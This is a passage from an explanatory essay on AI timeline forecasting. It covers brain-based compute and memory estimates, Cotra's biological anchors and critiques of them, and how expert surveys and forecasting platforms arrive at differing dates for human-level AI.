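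Moravec's estimate depends more on whether the rest of the brain computes as densely as the retina. In a published exchange about the paper, Anders Sandberg proposed comparing numbers of neurons instead of volumes. The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would reduce the estimate to between 10¹² and 10¹³ instructions per second. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's figure might be too small, but this comparison implies that it is too large. Moravec replied that volume is the better guide, because evolution can make one large neuron as easily as two small ones. He admitted that the retina may be unusually efficient because vision is so important, or unusually inefficient because it has to be thin and transparent.

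Sandberg made a separate estimate from the wiring of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He assumed 10⁸ columns of about 100 neurons, with each column connected to 1% of the others, which gives 10¹⁴ connections. At 100 signals per second and one instruction per signal, the total is 10¹⁶ instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. But Sandberg also counts 30 billion neurons in the cortex, which makes 3 × 10⁸ columns. The number of connections grows with the square of the number of columns, so the unrounded figure raises the total to about 10¹⁷ instructions per second.

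Moravec turned an operating speed into a date by asking when the hardware would be cheap. The largest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, and he expected their successors to be powerful enough for a human mind within a decade. But such machines cost tens of millions of dollars, and he thought nobody would use one to do what any person can do. He therefore based his date on when a $1,000 machine would be powerful enough, which he predicted would happen in the 2020s.

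Moravec had worked on this calculation since the early 1970s. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounts how it changed:

| When | Operations per second | Basis | When the hardware would exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | Switching operations in the brain | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | Retina, scaled by number of neurons | 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
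| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | Retina, scaled by volume | About 2030, for $1,000 |

Moravec's predicted date changed most when he stopped assuming a budget the size of the Apollo program's. Between the mid-1980s and the 1990s, he raised the computing requirement tenfold and cut the assumed price to a tenth, but the date stayed about the same because the price of computing had started to fall faster. That faster fall happened to offset his revisions, so the steady date is not evidence that either figure was accurate.

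Moravec supported his claim that AI would arrive with the hardware by pointing out that robot vision had improved as computers did. At 1 MIPS a program could track a white line, at 10 MIPS it could follow complex patches of grey, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected that these examples came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed to depend on processing speed. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, which faster computers would not necessarily help with. Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs.

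Hanson also asked whether, on Moravec's view, it would help to dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a small model in which computing power per dollar doubles every year. If 1,000 researchers each start with a 100-MIPS computer, each machine reaches 100 million MIPS in year 20. If ten researchers share the same total budget, each machine reaches that speed in year 14. But Moravec did not think ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. His model therefore also needs the number of discoveries still to make, which cannot be estimated from the brain's speed.

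### How much does a brain store?

Moravec estimated the brain's storage from its synapses, the connections between neurons. He assumed that each of 100 trillion (10¹⁴) synapses can hold about one byte, which gives 100 terabytes. Other estimates of the number of synapses range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁵.

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer used measurements of what people remember to estimate the useful content of an adult's long-term memory. His several methods gave results of around 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, which is nearly a million times less than Moravec's figure.

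Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, explains one of the methods, which Landauer used. Landauer treated memory like a telephone line that carries information from the past to the future. He analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music, and were tested minutes or days later. The tests were often multiple choice, so that they could detect even vague memories. Picking the right picture out of four takes two bits of information if each was equally likely. To allow for lucky or intelligent guesses, the experimenters often compared these people with others who had never seen the material. Landauer then divided the amount remembered by the time spent studying.

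The learning rate was close to two bits per second for every kind of material. Someone who learned at that rate for sixteen hours a day over seventy years would take in about 3 × 10⁹ bits, or 370 megabytes.

The estimates differ so much because they measure different things. Landauer measured information that people took in and could later use in a test. A synapse-based estimate multiplies the number of places where a brain might store something by a guess about how much each can hold. Many synapses may hold the same information, and many may be used for seeing, moving or understanding speech instead of recording facts. Merkle points out that Landauer's method also leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. Landauer stressed the distinction in the title of a later paper, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988).

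Landauer's measurement does not establish Merkle's conclusion that a machine with human skills might need little more hardware than people had in 1988, if they knew how to organise it. A machine with 125 megabytes might have room for everything a person remembers but not for the abilities that make the memories useful. Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because the brain has much more capacity than the facts require.

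The choice between these estimates can move the forecast date by decades. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. One chip could hold Landauer's 125 megabytes hundreds of times over, but Moravec's 100 terabytes would fill 1,250 chips. If the price of memory halved every two and a half years, 1,250 chips' worth would take about 26 years to fall to today's price for one chip's worth. Slower storage such as hard disks is cheaper, but the processors might then be idle most of the time, waiting for data.

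### Carlsmith's four methods

The most thorough attempt to estimate the brain's speed is Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has since become Coefficient Giving. He considered four methods:

- **Mechanistic:** Estimate the compute needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce what it does. If 10¹⁴ synapses each receive one signal a second, for example, and a computer needs ten FLOP to imitate the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Sandberg's calculation was of this kind.
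- **Functional:** Find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and scale up, as Moravec did with the retina. One can also use the visual cortex and compare it with image-recognition networks.
- **Limit:** Use physics to find a maximum. Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.
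- **Communication:** Use the rate at which information moves around the brain as evidence of how much it computes. Carlsmith discussed this method only briefly.

Carlsmith found the mechanistic estimates the most convincing and thought it plausible that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would be enough. He thought 10¹⁵ would probably be enough, and put the chance that a computer needs more than 10²¹ below 10%. He gave less weight to the functional estimates, because researchers do not know exactly what the visual cortex does and the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain.

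These are estimates of what would be enough with the right software. The minimum may be lower, since the brain's way of thinking may not be the most efficient. The estimates also don't show that a particular computer could do the job. Carlsmith assumed the machine had enough memory and could move data quickly enough to keep its processors busy, which is often untrue. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all its synapses, so his program had to rebuild the simulated anatomy at every step. Carlsmith also warned that the experts he happened to interview may have leaned towards low estimates.

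The range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ is a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If the compute a developer can afford doubles every 2.5 years, it reaches the top of the range 33 years after the bottom. The table shows how this gap changes with the rate of progress. The last column gives the delay if the requirement is 10²¹ FLOP per second instead of 10¹⁵.

| Affordable compute doubles every | From 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | From 10¹⁵ to 10²¹ |
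|---|---|---|
| 1 year (Moravec's rate for the late 1990s) | 13 years | 20 years |
| 1.5 years (Schmidhuber) | 20 years | 30 years |
| 1.9 years (Wiblin's 30% annual fall in price) | 26 years | 39 years |
| 2.5 years | 33 years | 50 years |

The second rate comes from the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who said in IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) that computing becomes ten times cheaper every five years. In the same article, Nick Bostrom suggested that the cortex performs 10¹⁶ or 10¹⁸ operations per second. The hundredfold difference between Bostrom's two figures alone changes the date by ten to seventeen years at the last three rates.

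By 2020, however, fast enough hardware already existed, despite the uncertainty about the brain's speed. A V100, a chip for AI work, performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and cost around $10,000, so ten of them would have provided 10¹⁵ for about $100,000. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku performed about 4 × 10¹⁷, more than the top of Carlsmith's plausible range. Anyone still basing a date on the brain therefore had to explain what human-equivalent AI needed besides fast hardware.

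### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec had mostly asked how much compute it would take to run a mind, not how much it would take to train one. Training can take far more. An image-recognition network that Carlsmith cites uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture, but developers used about 10¹⁹, a billion times as much, to train it. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train a mind.

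Cotra's 2020 report tried to date "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It estimated the training compute that such a system would require with the methods of 2020, using several comparisons with biology, or "anchors":

- **The lifetime anchor** is the amount of computing a human brain does while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, thirty years (about 10⁹ seconds) comes to roughly 10²⁴ FLOP.
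- **The neural-network anchors** are based on training an artificial network about as large as a brain. One estimates how many parameters (adjustable numbers) the network would have and how many examples it would need, then calculates the cost of training. The versions differ in how much experience the network needs before it can tell whether it has done well. Learning to predict the next word gives an answer at once, while learning to run a project may take months per attempt.
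- **The genome anchor** assumes that the network needs only about as many parameters as the human genome holds bytes. The genome contains a few billion bits, far too few to specify every connection in the brain.
- **The evolution anchor** adds up the computing done by the brains of all our ancestors, on the assumption that people might have to repeat evolution's search. An estimate of this kind from about 2006, which Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, recalls only roughly, came to 10⁴³ operations.

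Cotra gave most of the weight to the neural-network anchors. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, reports that she saw a 50% chance that 10³⁵ FLOP, a hundred billion times the lifetime anchor, would be enough with 2020 methods.

Forecasters turn a compute requirement into a date by projecting three trends. Chips become cheaper, developers spend more, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the same result. According to Yudkowsky, Cotra estimated that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years.

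A simplified example shows how the trends combine. A thousand V100s would have cost $10 million in 2020 and could have performed about 10²⁴ FLOP in a hundred days. If the requirement is 10³⁵ FLOP, the gap from that starting point is a factor of 10¹¹, or 36.5 doublings. Suppose the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, better algorithms halve the requirement just as fast, and spending rises 10,000-fold to $100 billion, then levels off.

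| What improves | Years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware only | 91 | 2111 |
| Hardware and spending | 58 | 2078 |
| Hardware and algorithms | 46 | 2066 |
| All three | 29 | 2049 |

The last date is close to 2050, the median Yudkowsky gives for Cotra's report, although her model was much more detailed and spread its probability over many requirements. If algorithms halve the requirement every two years instead of every three, the last date comes about six years earlier. A thousandfold error in the requirement moves it by about twelve years. The choice of anchor matters far more, because with the same three trends developers could already have afforded the lifetime anchor in 2020 but could not afford the evolution anchor, at 10⁴³, until about 2082.

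In a 2022 update, Cotra moved her median ten years earlier, to about 2040. In the example, ten years correspond to eight doublings, so a requirement about 250 times smaller would have moved the date by the same amount. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that central estimates from later compute-based models now fall even earlier, in the 2030s. Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to challenge the main assumptions and test how much each one affects the result, because these models already influence investment.

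### Does the brain's consumption matter to a machine?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejects the whole method. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in very different ways. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we know so little about how a brain uses it or how a future AGI would.

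The date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Yudkowsky argues that forecasters can plot the first on a graph, but have no graph for the second and know almost nothing about the third. More careful estimates of the brain's speed and storage do not help with the second or the third.

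Yudkowsky is confident that a good enough designer could match a brain with fewer operations than the brain uses. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain must do an enormous number of operations at once, while a chip can do billions one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one with the same total number of operations, but the reverse is often impossible. He also estimates that the brain uses around half a million times more energy than the physical minimum, and thinks it implausible that evolution did much better with the brain's software. These arguments don't establish how much computation the first AGI will need, because its designers may know far less than the best possible designer would.

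The essay is written as a series of invented conversations, and several readers thought it treated Moravec unfairly. The Moravec in the essay predicts human-level AI in about 2010 and believes that two errors would shift the date by only about seven years. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that Moravec's 1988 book had predicted that a supercomputer would have the necessary computing power before 2010 and a personal computer would have it by 2030, and that the book seemed to expect AI between those dates. Another reader quoted Moravec as saying that a thousandfold error would shift the date by 20 years.

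Yudkowsky's objection to Cotra is harder to answer. If better algorithms halve the compute required every two or three years, the methods of 2006 should match those of 2021 when given about fifty times as much compute. Yudkowsky doubts they would, because networks with many layers barely worked in 2006 and extra compute did little to improve them. The computer scientist Vanessa Kosoy similarly asked in the comments whether a bigger computer could make ELIZA, a simple scripted chatbot from the 1960s, compete with GPT-3. If extra compute stops improving a method before it reaches the goal, no amount is enough, so there may be no answer to how much compute the methods of 2020 would need.

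Chess offers some evidence for both sides. Christiano described experiments suggesting that a modern chess program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning more than a thousandfold, so hardware had contributed more than software. But software seemed far more important for matching the best programs of 2015, because the old programs could not make good use of the extra computing power.

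Carl Shulman, who studies AI forecasting, defended the focus on hardware. Over the history of AI, compute has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few orders of magnitude, and he thinks hardware explains more of the progress. Many new algorithms also work well only on large computers, so researchers may find them when the hardware makes them worthwhile. If so, the unpredictable progress in algorithms depends partly on the predictable growth of hardware.

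Other defenders treat the anchors only as upper bounds on the compute AI should need. They argue that evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, so people should be able to do it with the same amount of computing power, and perhaps with much less. On this view, better ideas can only make AI arrive sooner.

Whether the brain gives a sound upper bound on when human-equivalent AI will arrive depends on the anchor. By 2020, computers had exceeded the brain's 20 watts and 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, but neither was enough to produce human-equivalent AI, so both figures failed as upper bounds. The lifetime anchor is no more reliable, because a newborn's brain already has a structure that took evolution hundreds of millions of years to find. The evolution anchor is the most defensible bound because it includes that search, although it leaves out the computation needed to simulate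 a world for the ancestors to live in. Its bound of 10⁴³ FLOP still rules out very little, because AI could arrive at any time before 2082 without contradicting it.

### What happened when computers passed the thresholds?

Computing power of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second cost $10,000 in 2020. At Wiblin's estimated rate of price decline, it would cost about $1,200 by 2026. The table applies the same rate to the other estimates, counting one instruction as one FLOP. Its figures cover only the chips, and actual prices vary.

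| Estimate of the brain's speed | Operations per second | Chips in 2020 | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of Carlsmith's plausible range | 10¹³ | $1,000 | $120 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $10,000 | $1,200 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | $100,000 | $12,000 |
| Sandberg, 1998 | 10¹⁶ | $1 million | $120,000 |
| Top of Carlsmith's plausible range | 10¹⁷ | $10 million | $1.2 million |

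Moravec predicted a $1,000 machine in the 2020s, so his hardware forecast was very good for one made nearly thirty years ahead. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast was much less accurate. Yudkowsky reports that in 2001 Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to perform 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second by 2023. At these prices, that much computing power would still cost about $235,000 in 2026.

Moravec was therefore right about the price of the hardware, but a $1,200 computer does not have the abilities of a person. This is evidence against the idea that human-level software follows almost automatically once the hardware is cheap. It is consistent with the writer Gwern Branwen's weaker claim, in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, that serious research can begin only once people have cheap hardware.

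Training runs have also passed the lifetime anchor. If 100,000 of the systems OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra each performed only 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, together they would match 100,000 brains at Carlsmith's middle figure, or 1,000 at the top of his plausible range. Over a hundred days of continuous use, they would perform nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, about a thousand times the lifetime anchor.

If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a person learns to hold a job with a thousandth of the compute used to train Astra. Yet by Marcus's count Astra still fails most of his ten tasks, so more compute than a brain uses in a lifetime was not enough to produce a system that matches people at everything. Either current training methods use compute far less efficiently than a growing brain does, or people are born with much of what Astra has to learn.

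Astra's implications for Cotra's larger anchors are less clear. If algorithms had improved at the rate in the example, 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 would achieve as much as about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 2020 methods, which is still 20 million times less than 10³⁵. At the same rates, and with no further rise in spending, closing that gap would take another thirty years. Someone who thinks Astra is close to transformative AI must conclude that the requirement was much lower than 10³⁵ FLOP or that algorithms have improved much faster than the example assumes. Someone who thinks Astra still lacks essential abilities can keep the high requirement, or reject compute as the measure and ask how long the missing abilities will take to invent.

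## What dates do surveys and forecasting platforms give, and why do they differ?

Recent surveys and forecasting platforms give median dates for human-equivalent AI that range from about 2030 to 2098. Much of this range comes from differences in the questions, though forecasters also disagree about AI. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, those asked about tasks gave a median date of 2042, while those asked a very similar question about occupations gave 2098.

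### Whom did the early surveys ask?

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists on when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces figures from Michie's graph: 1% chose ten years, 17% twenty, 19% fifty and 25% more than fifty. At a 2006 Dartmouth College conference, 41% of those who voted thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would.

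People who worked on AGI gave earlier dates. Twenty-one participants in an AGI conference in 2009 gave a 50% chance to a machine passing the Turing test by 2040, and the same chance to one doing Nobel-level research by 2045. Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 experts in 2011 and probably 2012. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, only 20 of them gave full numerical answers, with medians of 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%. Kruel asked about AI roughly as good as humans, "perhaps unevenly", at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, so a system could qualify without being able to do other work such as cooking, nursing or selling.

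Müller and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013.

| Group | Answered | Median date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| Two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 |
| **All** | **170 of 549** | **2040** |

Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. One expert objected that nobody could say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom also came to think they should have said whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do. AI Impacts later used the same name for the much harder target of doing every task better and more cheaply than people.

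People from the AGI conferences made up 42% of the respondents and gave the earliest date, which did much to bring the overall median down to 2040. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, and that researchers who work on general intelligence may be predisposed to expect it soon. The median for the most-cited authors alone was 2050.

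The method of averaging mattered even more. The mean date for a 50% chance was 2081, because the form accepted any year up to 5000 and some people chose very distant ones. Both the mean and the median left out anyone who ticked "never", as 28 people did for the 90% date. If those 28 answers count as later than any year, the median for the 90% date moves to about 60% of the way through the list of dates given, ordered from earliest to latest.

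### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or, since 2023, in one leading journal. This sample is much broader than a single conference audience. In the first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 of 1,634 researchers (21%) replied. In 2023, Grace and colleagues offered $50 for each reply and got 2,778, a response rate of 15%. They kept the invitation vague so that people's views on the subject would not affect who took part.

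AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 2,052 people replied to 19,874 invitations, and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences.

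| Year of survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The date for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the 14 months before the next survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that period. The survey's expansion from two venues to six in 2023 does not explain the change, because researchers from the original two venues gave very similar answers to those from the other four.

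Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace and colleagues shared 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, and the expected dates for these moved earlier by one year on average. Most of these tasks were less than ten years away, so their dates could not move as far. But the wait for HLMI also fell by a much larger proportion, about a third, than the wait for the average task. Researchers do not seem to have estimated their HLMI dates by adding up how long particular abilities would take.

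Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents did. Experience and number of citations made no significant difference.

An intelligence revolution could come years after HLMI. In 2023 the median respondent saw a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of HLMI and an 80% chance within thirty years. These figures have not changed since 2016, although the forecast date for HLMI has moved 14 years earlier. Someone who accepts 2047 for HLMI could expect explosive progress to begin in the 2050s or 2060s.

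### Tasks or occupations?

The gap between the last two dates in each row is the best evidence that wording affects the forecasts. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that each respondent got one of the two questions at random. The two groups should therefore have had similar opinions about AI, so the 69-year gap in 2023 must come mostly from the questions.

The two groups' answers are hard to reconcile, although no individual respondent had to contradict themselves to produce the gap. Occupations consist of tasks, so full automation should be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. But the first group gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, while the second gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. If the chance rises evenly between those dates, the second group's answers imply about a 15% chance by 2047.

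Both questions ask only about feasibility, so the difference between their answers should not reflect the time machines would take to actually replace workers. The second question defines full automation as the point when machines *could* be built to do every job. Sarma and colleagues, in a review for the research organisation RAND that was drafted mainly by language models and then revised by people, instead say that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment".

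Some respondents may have misread the question in the same way, however. Grace and colleagues list this as one possible explanation, along with three others:

- Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those who expected a war or a ban might have given later dates for full automation.
- The question about full automation came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. People also had to name an occupation that machines would take over among the last. Thinking about hard cases may have made the whole target seem further away.
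- People may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work.

Respondents' answers about which occupations would be automated last give some reason to doubt the physical-work explanation. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), health care (56) and management (49). If they had mainly expected slow progress in robotics to cause the delay, more of them would probably have named plumbers or roofers. The effect of thinking about hard cases fits these answers better, but Grace and colleagues did not test it separately.

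The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked what researchers could be imagining for the decades between the two dates. AI research is itself a task, so if both dates were right, machines would do it better and more cheaply than people for two generations without automating the remaining jobs. That history is hard to believe, so the two dates make more sense as two guesses about one event.

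Whoever reports a survey chooses which estimate to headline. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) called its own headline date biased because it left out the answers about full automation. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers to both questions from the 2023 survey and finds a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The same survey can therefore support either a 50% chance by 2047 or a 20% chance by 2048, depending on whether the answers about full automation are included.

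### A year or a probability?

Wording changed the dates even when the target stayed the same. Grace and colleagues asked half the participants how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. They asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, 17 years away, while the second group's implied a 50% chance by 2057, 34 years away.

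A person with a settled opinion should give consistent answers to both versions. The wait was twice as long in one version as in the other, which suggests that many researchers had no settled opinion and worked out an answer from the numbers they were shown. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight, and the well-known date of 2047 is a compromise between two groups whose answers differed by 17 years.

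An effect of this kind does not fully explain the shift since 2022, because even the later version's 34 years was shorter than the 37 years AI Impacts reported for both versions together in the previous survey.

To get a date, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, which gives that person's probability of arrival by any given year. They then averaged the curves and found the year when the average reached 50%.

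Suppose a survey has only two respondents. Ann is certain that HLMI will arrive by 2040, and Bob is certain that it will arrive after 2100. The average of their probabilities reaches 50% in 2040 and stays there until 2100. If Ann instead gives a 1% chance that HLMI will arrive after 2100, the average is only 49.5% in 2040 and does not reach 50% until after 2100. This small change in one forecast delays the 50% date by more than sixty years.

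Real respondents' forecasts overlap far more than Ann's and Bob's, but their averages can also rise slowly. In the 2023 survey, the average chance of HLMI rose from 10% by 2027 to 50% by 2047, or two percentage points a year. The chance of full automation took 79 years to rise from 10% to 50%, or about half a point a year. An error of five points would therefore move the date for HLMI by two or three years and the date for full automation by about ten. This helps explain why the date for full automation has changed so much between surveys, including by 48 years between 2022 and 2023.

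The date for full automation also depends heavily on the fitted curves. The combined date of 2116 was 93 years away, but the participants who estimated probabilities for fixed periods considered only the next 10, 20 and 50 years. Their forecasts beyond 50 years were extrapolated from the fitted curves. A range of dates is therefore more informative than the median, especially for full automation.

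### What do newer panels and platforms say?

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month. The panel's experts include computer scientists, economists and people who work in technology (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute also surveys the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

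In the spring of 2026 the institute asked about AGI, which it defined as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) gives the median date as 2050.

That date is eight years later than AI Impacts' date for HLMI, even though the panel's target looks easier in most respects. HLMI must be able to do every task, including physical ones, at a lower cost than a human. The panel also answered sixteen months later, when AI had improved a good deal. The strictness of the definition therefore cannot explain the panel's later date, which is probably due to who was asked and how.

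The panel's groups also differ about nearer events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the groups estimated when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median date was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

Even a careful survey is easy to misreport. An earlier LEAP question asked what share of the panel would later say that AI progress had been "rapid" by 2030. The average expert answered 23%, and the institute's report presented this as the probability of rapid progress. But an expert who was sure that progress would be moderate would also answer 23% if they expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected the report after readers objected.

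A smaller poll from October 2026 gives much earlier dates. The news site Cybernews asked 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research about a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones outside its original training, at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The middle respondent therefore expected it around 2029.

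This definition does not require a system to perform every task or to be cheap, so it is far easier to meet than HLMI. The sample is also small. About 66% of the respondents thought AGI existed or was at most five years away, and 52.4% thought it required a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% must have given both answers, so expecting AGI soon does not always mean believing that current methods will be enough.

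On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, anyone can make a prediction and change it whenever they like. The platform must eventually decide whether an event has happened, so each question has rules for what counts. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that in early 2026 Metaculus users gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. In 2020 their median forecast was about fifty years away.

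Sarma and colleagues report a similar fall, from fifty years to about five years from 2025. Metaculus has separate questions for "weak" and "strong" AGI, and Sarma and colleagues note that the dates moved closer even where the rules include tests of robotics. Fixed rules make a forecast easier to check, but a system that passed all the tests in a Metaculus question might still be unable to do many jobs. A date of 2033 for passing the tests is therefore compatible with a much later date for HLMI.

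A forecast with no rules for judging it may be impossible to score. The *State of AI Report 2026*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October, ends its predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee points out that it does not define AGI. The report does grade its other predictions. It counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

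Sarma and colleagues consider it significant that surveys, platforms and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates. The agreement would be stronger evidence if these methods were independent. Forecasters on a platform can read the surveys, and everyone saw the same new chatbots, so all the forecasts could reflect an overreaction to the same news. Sarma and colleagues also stress that almost no long-range AGI forecasts have reached their predicted dates, which leaves little basis for judging any method's reliability.

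### How accurate have such forecasts been?

Past predictions give little reason to trust experts' dates. Müller and Bostrom cite work by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the view that predictions about AI are often inaccurate, and add that such predictions tend to put success about 25 years away, no matter when they are made. In BreezyScroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, the philosopher Émile Torres mentions a 2012 study, apparently by Armstrong and Sotala, that found experts' long-term predictions no more accurate than those of non-experts.

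The surveys only partly fit the 25-year pattern. The median date was about 23 years away for Kruel's experts and about 27 years away for Müller and Bostrom's respondents. But in the AI Impacts surveys, the predicted wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. If researchers had just been repeating a comfortable number, the wait should have stayed the same.

None of the surveys' median dates for human-level AI has passed, but the dates by which respondents gave it a 10% chance have begun to pass. Those dates were 2022 for Müller and Bostrom's respondents, and 2025 for Kruel's experts and the 2016 AI Impacts survey. If none of these targets has been met, that doesn't show that the forecasts were wrong, since an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

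Forecasts for single abilities are easier to check, and some were far too late. The 2009 conference group gave 2040 as the date when AI would pass the Turing test, but GPT-4.5 passed a version of it in 2025. In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2050 AI could solve a long-standing mathematical problem from a list, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human help. OpenAI's internal model found a proof for one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in 2026. If it found the proof without help, the milestone came 24 years before the median date.

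Forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress over shorter periods. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with about eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when these leaders said something would happen in six months, a good guess would have been six to eighteen months. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 also underestimated progress.

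This record is a reason to move survey dates earlier, but it does not show by how much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. Both groups predicted the year's progress about equally well. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two forecasters can therefore make the same correct predictions about next year's AI progress and still disagree by decades about when human-equivalent AI will arrive.

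## How are forecasts of arrival within a few years calculated?

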